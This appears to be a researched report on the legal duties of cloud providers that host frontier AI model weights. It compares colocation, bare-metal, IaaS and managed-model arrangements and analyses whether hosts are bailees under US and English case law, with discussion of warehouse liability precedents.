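# Custodial duties of cloud providers that host frontier model weights

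## What does a cloud provider hold when it hosts a frontier model?

The custodial duties of cloud providers are the obligations that a company may owe because another company's artificial intelligence (AI) model sits on its machines or in its buildings. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, rent most of the equipment they use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By June 30 it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the company's filing for a stock-market listing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the companies that supply computing power as "custodians of sensitive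 data and AI-related IP". That term describes their position, but it remains unsettled which legal duties come with it and to whom they are owed.

In this report, a host is any company whose machines or premises are used to store or run another company's model. This includes a landlord that supplies only a building and electricity, as well as a cloud company that runs the model itself.

### Weights and copies

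A model like the ones behind Claude or ChatGPT is a very long calculation, and its weights are the learned numbers in that calculation. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. When training stops, the developer has the weights as a set of files. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect such files from theft, put the weights of frontier models in the range of terabytes. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary consumer drive.

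According to RAND, someone who has a model's weight files needs only two more things to run it. One is enough computing power to answer questions, which is far less than training takes. The other is the architecture, the plan by which the numbers combine, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimated that running such a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Those figures are two years old, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a copy gives people a reason to steal one. A thief also avoids the developer's account checks and monitoring, which are part of the service around the model.

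Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a developer can gather its model weights on a few secured servers, whereas its research ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The servers that hold the weights often belong to a cloud provider.

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the developer's files in place and its service running, so the developer may not learn of the theft for a long time, if ever. The developer loses exclusive control of the weights, and nobody can restore it, since a thief who returns one copy may have kept another. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaked through people to whom the developer had given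 access, so neither case is evidence of failure by a host.

### Four ways to host a model

Hosting contracts differ in who controls the building, the machines, the software and the encryption keys. The keys make encrypted files readable, so a host that has both the encrypted weights and their key effectively holds the weights.

| Arrangement | Building | Machines | Software that runs the model | Encryption keys |
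|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Host | Developer, which may itself lease them | Developer | Developer |
| Bare metal | Host or the host's landlord | Host | Developer, on top of a thin layer of host software | Usually the developer |
| Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) | Host or the host's landlord | Host | Developer, on top of the host's virtualisation and storage software | Developer or host, often inside the host's key service |
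| Managed model service | Host or the host's landlord | Host | Host | Host |

In colocation, the developer puts its own servers in someone else's building. TeraWulf (2026), a data-centre company, announced on July 6 that Anthropic had signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. The site will supply about 401 megawatts to computing equipment, and TeraWulf expects the first part to open in the second half of 2027. A landlord has little need to know which chips its tenant installs, and SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's choice of chips for the campus was unclear.

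However, the developer may not own "the developer's servers". Anthropic's filing describes an approach called Anthropic Direct. Global Data Center Hub explains that the company leases the chips and places them in dedicated facilities that other firms operate on its behalf. Anthropic then controls the machines without owning them, and the on-site staff work for other firms. The asset manager Macquarie (2026) describes plans for a similar split, in which funds it manages and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, will jointly own a platform that will develop and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic.

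Under a bare-metal contract, the developer rents whole physical servers and runs its own software on them. The title of CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI includes the words "Bare Metal Environment". CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, supplies the machines, and on July 31, 2025 it announced a $2.6 billion loan to help buy and maintain equipment for its long-term contract with OpenAI. A CoreWeave loan document, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, covers an agreement with OpenAI of March 7, 2025 and later orders for "bare metal compute services". It treats the servers as collateral, so the lenders have a claim on the hardware that holds a developer's weights. Some host software also remains. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computing systems, records that customers reach CoreWeave's machines through Kubernetes, which assigns work to servers.

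IaaS involves more of the host's software. The customer typically rents virtual machines, along with storage and networking that the host runs. Virtual machines are slices of a physical server, and a host program called the hypervisor keeps them apart. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is one such host. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with AWS over ten years for Amazon's Trainium chips and up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse.

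A host has the most control over a model in a managed model service, where the developer delivers the model and the host runs it and sells access under its own terms. Amazon's Bedrock, generally available since September 2023, offers Claude in this way. Amazon's user guide for Bedrock has described the accounts that hold the models as belonging to Amazon's service team, with no access for the developers. The host therefore has a working copy that the developer cannot reach. Heim and colleagues nonetheless exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, because the customer buys a finished model and cannot freely use the hardware, so a rule that borrowed their definition would not cover these hosts.

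Real projects combine these arrangements. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal* describes a Texas deal in which Anthropic buys cloud service from Lambda, the chipmaker Nvidia holds the lease on the data centre, and Hut 8 appears to be developing the site. Only Lambda has a cloud contract with Anthropic, but Lambda, Nvidia and Hut 8 may all have staff or contractors who could get near the machines.

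### Where the host can reach the weights

When a developer rents infrastructure as a service to run a trained model, the weights first go into the host's storage as a few hundred files. The storage service encrypts the files and keeps several copies on separate drives in case one fails. If the developer encrypted the files before sending them and kept the key to itself, the host's staff cannot read them. More often, the host's own software encrypts the files and decrypts them for any request with the right permission. Protection then depends on who can grant that permission, which includes the developer's administrators, a thief with an administrator's password, and perhaps an employee of the host with control over the permission system.

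The host must load the stored files before the model can answer questions. A serving program requests the files, the storage service sends them across the host's internal network, and the program spreads them over the memory of many chips, because one chip cannot hold a frontier model. Some hosts add their own software to speed up loading. Lockwood notes that CoreWeave built its cache in-house. This is a temporary store that shortens the path from storage to chip, and it holds another copy of the files for as long as they stay in it.

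The weights are ordinarily unencrypted in the chips' memory, because the chips have to multiply with them. The host's access to them there depends heavily on the arrangement. Under IaaS, the hypervisor runs beneath the developer's program and could in principle read its memory, although a host can design the hypervisor so that its own staff have no way in. On bare metal there is no hypervisor, but the host still controls the firmware and the small management computer built into each server. In colocation the host has no software on the machine, so its employees would have to physically tamper with it. Confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even while in use, can block some of these means of access.

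Outsiders can also get in through the host's software. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that each layer an AI workload passes through has its own kinds of flaw. These layers include storage, computing, access management, the program that loads the model and the gateway that users reach. In July 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in an Nvidia toolkit that could let a program break out of its container, the software partition meant to confine it. The flaw exposed customers whichever cloud company they used.

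When a user sends a question, the gateway receives it, the chips run it through the weights, and an answer goes back, while the weights stay in place. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full set of weights. An exchange is a few kilobytes and a copy of the weights is terabytes, so a host that monitors its network has a fair chance of noticing a bulk copy leaving, though a thief could send it slowly to avoid detection. In a managed model service, the host also runs the gateway, so users' questions and the model's answers pass through its systems too.

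A provider may still hold the weights after a customer's contract ends. Chip memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but drives do not. Lockwood notes that CoreWeave puts older chips to other work when a contract term ends. Someone has to wipe the server before the next customer uses it, and on rented hardware only the host can be sure this was done.

### Who secures what

Cloud companies call their division of security work "shared responsibility". The host secures the infrastructure, and the customer secures what it puts there. In colocation, the host may be responsible for little more than locks, guards, power and cooling. With bare metal it is also responsible for the hardware and the network, and with IaaS for the hypervisor and the storage service as well. In a managed model service, it is responsible for nearly everything except the developer's own copy and the delivery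 of the model. Heim and colleagues stress that the two efforts complement each other. A developer's careless passwords can undermine the security of a well-guarded data centre.

Despite its name, the principle mostly separates two jobs. The contract and the law behind it, not the principle, determine who bears the loss when the host fails at its job. The principle also leaves the developer relying on work it cannot see. The Atlantic Council found that cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws in their services when customers have nothing to fix themselves. It added that newer, AI-focused clouds may lack the mature security operations of the large ones, and that scarce computing power may lead customers to choose quick access over security. Some very valuable model weights may therefore be going to the least experienced hosts.

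### Hosts that invest in developers, or compete with them

Cloud providers that host frontier models are often also investors in the companies that develop them. According to Augment Pulse, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic along with the April 2026 agreement, adding to an earlier $8 billion, and will invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets commercial milestones. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* records that Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its nonvoting stock in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a class of nonvoting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners".

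Google supplies chips to Anthropic, owns part of it and sells the rival Gemini models. In June 2026 Anthropic was also seeking Google's financial backing for its data-centre rent, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026). SpaceX owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude, yet in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use more than 300 megawatts of capacity at a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Augment Pulse puts the price at $1.25 billion a month.

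These ties give hosts conflicting incentives. A host that owns shares in the developer has a reason to guard the weights well, because it loses money if they leak. A host that sells a competing model could gain a great deal by looking at them. Google has both incentives. Nothing in these deals suggests that any host has abused its access, but a custodian with a rival product poses a different risk than a warehouse does, and a duty of care alone does not address it.

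### The developer, the public and the state

A host might owe duties to three parties. The most obvious is the developer, because it paid for the training, has a contract with the host and suffers the commercial loss. The developer can also bargain. If it needs chips quickly, it may accept weak promises or a low limit on damages, and that is its choice where only its own loss is concerned.

The public has no contract with anyone in the chain, but a thief could harm it by using a capable model without safeguards. RAND noted that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have implications far beyond its own company, and the same is true of a host's security team. Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have legal reasons to over-warn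 in such documents, so this warning is weak evidence of how likely the harm is. It is better evidence that the harm is foreseeable, which matters in any argument about whether a host should have guarded against it.

The state wants the weights kept from foreign intelligence services, and RAND treats theft by nation-states as a threat that developers must plan for. The state may also want the host's help. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers secure AI systems, keep records of their use, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Security serves the developer, the public and the state, but the other three roles make the host a source of information about its own customer, which the developer may not welcome. A host may also have to satisfy more than one state. Forkast, a trade publication, lists a six-year, $10 billion deal for capacity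 in Norway among Anthropic's many hosting arrangements, and weights that run there are subject to Norwegian as well as American law.

The three interests can conflict after a suspected theft. The developer may want silence while it investigates, the public would want a warning, and the state might prefer that the thief not know the theft has been noticed. The developer can release the host from promises made to the developer, but it cannot waive the host's duties to anyone else.

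## Does the law treat stored weights as property left in the host's care?

A developer that wants more from its host than the contract promises could argue that the host is a bailee, meaning a party that holds property belonging to another, the bailor. Coat checks, repair shops and warehouses are ordinary bailees. This relation, called bailment, requires the bailee to look after the property because it holds it, even if the two sides never discussed its care.

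Treating stored weights as bailed property could matter a great deal. *The New Bailments* (D'Onfro, 2022) describes bailment as a mandatory relationship, in which the parties can adjust the duty of care by contract but cannot disclaim it entirely. Bailment can also get a claimant past the economic loss rule, which in many US states stops a party to a contract from suing for negligence over a purely financial loss. New York law exempts bailees from that rule, as Judge Schofield explained in *Tekvet Technologies, Co. v. Newtek Business Services, Corp* (2016). A developer that had accepted a low limit on damages would therefore have good reason to plead bailment alongside breach of contract. The host would owe the duty to the developer, though, so it would not directly help members of the public whom a thief harmed with the model.

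### The elements of bailment

No US court appears to have decided whether a host is the bailee of a model's weights, so the argument has to proceed by analogy. The test for bailment varies between states. In *Krupa v. TIC Int'l Corp* (2023), Judge Sweeney wrote that under Indiana law a bailment arises when a bailor's personal property passes into the exclusive possession of the bailee and the bailee accepts it. Other definitions add an express or implied agreement that the bailee will return the property or deal with it as the bailor directs.

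Delivery is fairly easy to show. Indiana courts recognise constructive delivery, which does not require a physical handover, and uploading the weights puts a complete working copy on the host's machines. This can count as delivery even though the developer keeps its original files, unlike a car owner who leaves a car at a garage.

Acceptance is even easier to establish, because a bailee can accept by conduct, and a company that builds data centres for one developer knows what it is storing. A large cloud company might reply that its storage service accepts files automatically and that nobody there knew a frontier model was among them, but that defence would be more convincing for a small customer's account than for Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

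Possession is harder to establish because the bailee's possession has to be exclusive, a requirement that Sweeney noted separates bailments from leases and from cases of shared control. In the traditional example, a driver who hands the car keys to a parking attendant has usually made a bailment, while a driver who parks, locks the car and keeps the keys has usually only rented a space. On rented infrastructure, the developer's engineers can read, replace or delete the weights whenever they like, which looks more like renting a space. A host that holds the only usable encryption key to the files is closer to the attendant.

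The return requirement raises a different difficulty, because a host can meet it even after the weights are stolen. A host does not hand weights back, but the developer can download its files or order the host to delete them, and the wider definitions of bailment cover a bailee that follows the bailor's directions. If a thief copied every file, the host could still return them all intact, but the developer would have lost most of what made them valuable.

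### What kind of property the weights are

These elements matter only if one party can own weights and leave them with another. The law protects weights most clearly as trade secrets. In the United States, information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not have it. Weights fit that description well as long as the developer guards them, which includes choosing a careful host.

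Trade-secret law mainly targets people who take, use or disclose a secret improperly. It would apply to a thief, or to a host that studied a customer's weights to improve its own model, but it does not easily apply to a host that was only careless. The protection also ends once the weights become public, which is when a developer would most want a legal remedy.

US copyright protection for model weights is doubtful because copyright requires a human author, and although engineers write the training program and choose the data, the program sets the numbers. A developer could argue that its engineers' choices shaped the weights as a whole. Even if that argument succeeded, copyright would give the developer a right against copying but would not make the host a custodian of the weights. Copyright might also weaken a bailment claim, because the federal Copyright Act displaces some state-law claims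 that are essentially about copying.

A dispute over a hip-hop album shows how these protections overlap when a work is valuable because only one copy exists. The Wu-Tang Clan made a single copy of *Once Upon a Time in Shaolin* and sold it to Martin Shkreli, a pharmaceutical executive, who forfeited it after a fraud conviction. PleasrDAO, an art collective, then bought it for about $4 million. According to its complaint, Shkreli had kept digital copies, played them to thousands of listeners online and boasted, "i have the music, sold the plastic". In *PleasrDAO v. Shkreli*, Judge Chen (2025) dismissed some of the collective's claims but allowed others to proceed, including those for trade-secret theft and recovery of the property.

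The ruling helps developers because PleasrDAO had the original album throughout and complained only about the copies. But Chen decided only that the allegations could support a claim, and Shkreli was accused of deliberately keeping and sharing copies, unlike a host whose security failed.

Michels and Millard (2022), in *The New Things*, accept the English rule that mere information is not property, but argue that a digital file is more than information. They describe it as a distinct virtual object in the software layer of a computer system, and say the law could recognise it as a third category of property. Microsoft, itself a large host, has funded their research project. Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023) reach a related position in American law. They treat data as an intangible thing that people hold through tangible copies, and they discuss cloud storage as a bailment of data. They argue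 that this fits existing personal-property law and creates no sweeping new intellectual property right.

A property right in files would help a developer whose host deleted its weights or locked it out. It would help much less if a thief copied the weights, since copying leaves the original file unchanged. A right that also covered copying would start to resemble the broad new right that Grimmelmann and Mulligan disclaim.

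### D'Onfro's case and Newman's reply

D'Onfro argues that cloud storage can create a bailment. People and companies used to keep their photographs and documents themselves, and now Apple or Amazon holds them. If those belongings were tangible, bailment law would govern the relationship. The parties' expectations and incentives are the same for digital property, because people who entrust belongings to someone else still expect reasonable care. On this view, some of the disclaimers D'Onfro found in hosting contracts may be unenforceable.

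This account has to explain why so few courts have said so. D'Onfro attributes the shortage of rulings to the decline of litigation, the rise of arbitration, the dominance of contracts and the rules that send many disputes between citizens of different states to federal courts. These explanations are plausible for weights too, since a developer and a host that depend on each other for billions of dollars of computing have strong reasons to settle a dispute privately.

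Several of D'Onfro's premises hold for weights. A developer expects its host to keep them safe, and the files are its own product in a way that a customer's address is not. The premise about incentives is weaker, because a developer can negotiate with its host, unlike a consumer storing family photographs. The comparison with older storage also fails for weights in daily use. Someone who puts furniture in a warehouse stops using it, whereas a developer runs its model on the rented machines all day under its own control. D'Onfro's argument therefore fits an archived copy of the weights better than the copy used to serve customers.

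Newman (2024), in *Getting Possessive About Data*, accepts much of this, agreeing that digital files can be things and that property law does not exclude them for being intangible. Newman's objection concerns the purpose of possession. Only one person can wear a coat at a time, so a rule about who possesses the coat also settles who can use it. Many people can use a data file at once because each can have a copy. Newman argues that if use does not require exclusivity, the reasoning behind possession-based doctrines such as bailment no longer holds.

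The objection fits with Newman's broader work on bailment, which Smith (2016) praised in *Smith on Newman on Bailments* for its flowchart of the decisions people face when they encounter an object. A stranger can infer from physical possession that an object probably belongs to someone and that taking it would deprive them of it, but a file on a server gives no comparable signal. The dispute could eventually influence judges through the Restatement (Fourth) of Property, a summary of American law that is still being prepared. Newman and Smith's *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement* (2024) examines how the Restatement should deal with intangibles.

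For weights, Newman's weakest premise is that use does not require exclusivity. The premise is true in a narrow sense, since a developer's service keeps running after a theft. But the developer relies on exclusivity to sell something competitors cannot copy, which lets it recover the cost of training, and to keep the model behind its safeguards. A stolen copy interferes with both uses, much as Shkreli's recordings allegedly spoiled the uniqueness PleasrDAO had paid for.

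The value of keeping weights secret is a strong reason to impose a duty of care on hosts, but it does not show that a host has exclusive possession. A bailment depends on whether the host possesses the weights to the exclusion of the developer, whereas the developer wants the host to exclude everyone else. A host can share access with the developer and still keep the weights secret, and it can hold a copy that the developer cannot access and let it leak. A court that wanted to protect the developer could reach the same result through a duty of confidence or ordinary negligence, without deciding who possesses a file.

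### What American courts have decided

Most of the American cases began when hackers stole personal data that customers or employees had given to a company. The early rulings went against the claimants, and some of the reasons apply to weights better than others.

In *Richardson v. DSW* (2005), a federal court in Illinois accepted that intangible property could be the subject of a bailment, but dismissed the claim because the retailer had never agreed to return customers' information. Ommen, writing for a law firm that represents plaintiffs, criticised that reasoning in *Bailment Claims* (2015), pointing out that the court's own definition also covered property that the bailee deals with as the bailor directs.

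In *Detert et al v. Sony Computer Entertainment America LLC et al* (2012), Judge Battaglia dismissed a bailment claim brought after hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation Network. Criminals had taken the data, and Sony had not tried to keep it unlawfully. The judge also found it hard to see how customers had "delivered" personal information as property and expected it back, and ruled that the claim duplicated others such as negligence. A footnote distinguished an earlier ruling that treated an internet domain name as property that could be bailed.

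Two years later, the District of Minnesota decided *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, which followed a theft of data on about 110 million shoppers. The judge relied on both earlier rulings in rejecting the bailment claim, because Target had not agreed to return the information and third parties had stolen it. A bailment claim by customers of the games company Blizzard also failed, according to Ropes & Gray's *Recent California Decision Demonstrates Challenges Faced by Plaintiffs in Data Breach Litigation* (2013).

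A frontier developer could answer some of these objections. It can usually retrieve or delete its files, so its contract with the host may well contain something like an agreement to return them. Its weights are also a commercial asset that was expensive to make, so they are easier to see as property than a list of names and card numbers. The point about criminals would apply equally to weights, but it is the least persuasive of the courts' reasons, because a warehouse that leaves its door unlocked can be liable for what a burglar takes without proof that the warehouse wanted to keep the goods.

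Until January 2023, courts had almost uniformly refused to apply bailment law to data, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Yes, You Are My Data's Keeper* (2023). The first notable exception was Rodney Krupa's suit against TIC, a benefits administrator that had allegedly exposed his social security number, along with the data of more than 187,000 other people. TIC argued that he had suffered no injury. Judge Sweeney let the suit continue, reasoning that consumers entrust data to firms on the understanding that the firms will take reasonable care, and that bailment law applied.

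Sweeney drew on Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a Supreme Court case about police access to mobile-phone location records. Gorsuch wrote that "Entrusting your stuff to others is a bailment" and considered whether a phone company might hold a customer's records on that basis. The dissent is not binding, and it addressed whether customers keep their constitutional protection against searches, not whether a phone company is liable for a leak.

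Within eighteen months, a court in the same federal district declined to follow *Krupa*. In *Johnson v. Nice Pak Products, Inc.*, decided in the Southern District of Indiana in June 2024, employees of a wet-wipe maker sued after thieves took their personal information from the company. The court dismissed the bailment claim because the employer never had exclusive possession of the information, which the employees remained free to use and give to anyone. This is close to Newman's objection, although the court reached it by applying the ordinary elements of bailment. The employees' claims for negligence and breach of an implied contract survived, so they could still argue that the company should have protected their data.

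TekVet's case is a closer parallel for a developer. The company monitored cattle health and built prediction algorithms from the data, and it kept its data and software on a server at the web host CrystalTech. When TekVet fell behind on its payments in December 2013, CrystalTech took the data offline and, according to TekVet, promised to keep it until the debt was paid. TekVet paid in instalments, often late. After accepting a last payment of $137.47, CrystalTech allegedly told TekVet that it had already deleted everything.

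CrystalTech argued that it had only leased server space. Schofield replied that, even if the deal began as a lease, it arguably changed once CrystalTech cut off the customer's access and took exclusive control of the data. That, together with the company's assurances that it was keeping the server safe, was enough for TekVet to claim a bailment. Schofield was assessing the complaint and had not found CrystalTech liable.

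On this reasoning, a host would most clearly become a bailee if it suspended a developer's account during a dispute and kept the weights. While the developer can still reach its files, the relationship looks more like a lease. This leaves a gap, because weights can be stolen while the developer still has access. TekVet had also lost its data altogether, whereas a developer whose weights leak normally still has them.

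New York's law of conversion, the civil wrong of treating another's property as one's own, has a similar gap. The state's highest court extended conversion to electronic records in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), and a later ruling confirmed that claimants need only a better right to possess the data, not exclusive ownership (Commercial Division Blog, 2023). But other New York judges have refused conversion claims where the owner kept the use of its files, although one trial court took the opposite view in 2010 (Commercial Division Blog, 2023). A developer suing over copied weights would need judges to adopt that minority view.

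### England and the Digital Assets Act

English law is stricter. It has traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, which are physical objects, and things in action, which are rights that the owner can enforce only by suing, such as debts. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database refused to release it until the publisher paid its bill, as a garage may keep a repaired car. The Court of Appeal ruled against the company because that right depends on possession, and nobody can possess an intangible database, however much practical control they have over it. The case was not about bailment, but bailment also depends on possession, so the ruling is a serious obstacle for a developer arguing in England that its host is a bailee.

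The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* has since removed a different obstacle by providing that a thing can be the object of personal property rights even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. The Act took effect on December 2, 2025, in England and Wales and in Northern Ireland. Its single operative clause does not name any qualifying assets, which the government acknowledged in debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 9 contributions to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*. The Law Commission, which proposed the reform, had crypto-tokens "and potentially other assets" in mind, according to its *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*.

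Model weights are a poor match for the examples that prompted the Act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide, *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026), lists features by which English law has recognised property, including exclusive control and rivalrousness, meaning that one person's use prevents another's. A bitcoin has both, because its holder can spend it only once. Weights are not rivalrous, because a thief and the developer can run the same model at the same time.

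A developer could use Michels and Millard's distinction to claim property in the particular file on the host's system, but it would still have to show that the host possessed the file. New Zealand has gone further than England in treating digital files as property. Even there, Michels and Millard note, the conversion claim in *Henderson v Walker* (2019) failed because the defendant had neither deleted the files nor denied access to them.

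### The four hosting arrangements

The strength of the bailment argument varies with how much control the developer gives up, as the table shows for the weights themselves.

| Arrangement | What the host receives | Who can reach the weights in normal use | Resemblance to a bailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | At most the servers that hold the weights | Developer | Weak for the weights, possible for the servers |
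| Bare metal | Files on the host's own servers | Developer | Weak while the contract runs, stronger if the host locks the developer out |
| Infrastructure as a service | Files in the host's storage system | Developer, and sometimes the host | Moderate if the host controls the keys |
| Managed model service | A working copy in the host's own accounts | Host | Strongest |

A managed model service comes closest to a bailment. The developer delivers a copy for a stated purpose, and the host knowingly accepts it. Where the developer has no access to that copy, as with Amazon's Bedrock, the host has exclusive possession of it. The host can meet the return requirement by deleting the copy when the agreement ends.

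The host would probably object that it holds the copy under a licence, to run its own business. That does not rule out a bailment, since someone who rents a car for their own use is still a bailee. A better objection is that the developer still has its own copy of the weights, so a court that followed the New York conversion cases might find that the developer had lost nothing.

Under infrastructure as a service, whether the host is a bailee could depend on who holds the encryption keys. If the developer keeps them, the stored files are much like a locked car in a rented space. If the host's key service can decrypt the weights, the developer has given up more control, but both parties can still access the files, and Sweeney treated shared control as something other than bailment.

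Bare-metal hosting looks even more like a lease, because the developer runs the whole machine. The comparison is weaker after the contract ends. If weights remain on a drive after the developer loses access, only the host can reach them, although it may not want them. Sweeney's ruling describes a constructive bailment, which arises when someone lawfully comes to hold another's property in circumstances where justice requires them to keep it safe. Leftover weights would fit that description quite well if a court accepted that they were property.

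Colocation is unusual because it involves physical servers, which are clearly property that a person can leave in someone's care. However, a developer that leases a building ordinarily takes possession of the space, so its landlord does not hold the contents. Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, describes a claim that Lotte brought against the owner of a warehouse containing its batteries. Under Virginia law, the owner was not a bailee because it had never had exclusive possession of the batteries. TeraWulf, Anthropic's landlord in Kentucky, would be in a similar position if it supplied only the building and power.

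A company that operates the site is a more plausible bailee, especially if its staff control the doors, receive deliveries and replace faulty parts. Colocation agreements often try to avoid a bailment by describing the deal as a licence to use space, and some state that the operator takes no custody of the customer's equipment. Because such a clause denies that a bailment ever began, rather than disclaiming the duty of care, D'Onfro's rule against disclaiming that duty would not necessarily defeat it. The clause may still not be conclusive. Schofield looked past CrystalTech's standard terms to what the company later promised and did, and a court could do the same with an operator whose technicians handle the servers every day.

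If one of those technicians removed a failed drive and it disappeared, the loss would be physical and bailment law would apply fairly easily, but the drive might be worth only a few hundred dollars. The developer would also have to persuade the court that the operator had accepted responsibility for the weights on it. Courts have generally held the keeper of a closed container responsible for contents that it knew about or should have expected, and an operator that guards racks for a frontier developer would have difficulty denying that it expected them to hold a model.

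## What care does a custodian owe, and who must prove what went wrong?

If a court held that a host was the bailee of a developer's weights, the host would have to take reasonable care of them but not guarantee their safety. Ordinary negligence law sets much the same standard, so the developer would benefit mainly from bailment's rules on evidence, which can require the host to explain a loss, and from the rules on when a liability cap fails.

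### From strict liability to reasonable care

English law once held bailees to a much harsher standard. In *Southcote's Case* (1601), a man who had accepted goods for safekeeping had to pay for them even though a robber had taken them. In *The Bailee at Common Law*, a lecture in *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes traced this rule to early Germanic and English law, under which only the person who had been keeping stolen cattle could pursue the thief. The owner could claim only against the keeper, so the keeper had to make good the loss. Owners later gained the right to sue thieves themselves, but the strict rule survived for centuries.

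Chief Justice Holt abandoned strict liability for most bailees in *Coggs v. Bernard* (1703). William Bernard had agreed to move several barrels of brandy without pay, and 150 gallons spilled when one broke during unloading. Holt held Bernard liable for his carelessness. Holt kept strict liability for common carriers and other paid bailees who served the public, but Holmes noted that by the 1880s courts were not applying it to grain elevators or deposit vaults, which also kept property for the public for a fee.

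American warehouses owe reasonable care under section 7-204 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted with variations. New York's version, published by the State Senate as *Duty of Care; Contractual Limitation of Warehouse's Liability* (2014), requires the care that "a reasonably careful person would exercise under similar circumstances". Unless the contract provides otherwise, the warehouse is not liable for losses that such care could not have avoided. The section covers stored goods, so a court would have to apply it to weights by analogy. New York courts expect less of someone who stores property for free, but that exception would not apply to a host with a contract worth billions.

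The "similar circumstances" would include the value of the weights and the kind of thief they attract. A host that knows foreign intelligence services may want a model must take more care than one that stores holiday photographs. But the host would not be liable if a state agency got past every precaution that a careful company would have taken. A developer that wants protection against the most capable thieves has to obtain it by contract.

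### When the whole industry is careless

A host accused of carelessness would probably answer that it did what other cloud companies do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit held that following industry custom is not a complete defence. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the last barge in each tow off New Jersey. Each tug carried its master's own radio receiver, but neither receiver worked, so the masters missed an evening forecast of stronger winds. Four other tows had already taken shelter after the milder morning forecast.

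Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner of the lost tows had arguably followed common practice. Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

Hand had strong evidence before him. A suitable receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, some tugs already carried one, and the master of one tug testified that he would have turned in to shelter if he had heard the later forecast. A developer suing its host would need similar evidence about a particular safeguard, including proof that the safeguard would have stopped the theft. Common practice would still matter, since Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence. But very few companies host frontier models, and they have not done so for long, so a host would have trouble showing a settled practice.

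Because the barges were also unseaworthy, the tugs' owner had to pay only half of the barge owner's loss. A cloud provider would probably argue for a similar reduction if the developer's own administrators had been careless with their passwords.

### Two New York warehouses

When stored goods are lost, the owner often cannot find out what happened inside the warehouse, so New York's courts require the warehouse to explain the loss. Two cases show how much that requirement can matter.

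In *Claflin v. Meyer*, burglars used a ladder to climb from the tenement next door up a blank wall more than twenty feet high to a warehouse roof. They emptied packages on the third floor and put them back carefully to delay discovery, much as a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place. The Superior Court of New York City (1877) required the warehouse to show that its lack of care had not caused the loss. The New York Court of Appeals (1878) reversed that decision. Judge Samuel Hand wrote that a warehouse's unexplained failure to return goods is evidence of negligence. Once the evidence shows a theft or a fire, however, the owner must prove that the warehouse's negligence led to it.

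The owners in *Claflin* admitted the burglary in their own pleadings and offered no proof of negligence. Defence witnesses testified that the roof hatch was as strong as those on similar warehouses. The court found this sufficient but ordered a new trial at which the owners could bring better evidence. A developer in their position today could use *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that the industry's usual security was itself too weak.

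The second case began in 1974, when a metals trader left 845 pounds of indium, worth $100,000, with Municipal Warehouse. The warehouse receipts limited Municipal's liability to $50. Municipal billed the trader monthly for almost two years, but when the trader asked for one of its three lots, Municipal could find none of the metal. It blamed theft, citing a series of alarms, the ease of carrying off small bars, and a recently dismissed employee who probably knew the metal's value.

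In *I.C.C. Metals, Inc. v. Municipal Warehouse Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals ruled that Municipal's evidence proved only that a theft was possible, and that a warehouse must show what happened. Since Municipal had not done so, the court treated the loss as conversion. A limit on damages does not protect a warehouse that converts goods, so Municipal owed the full $100,000.

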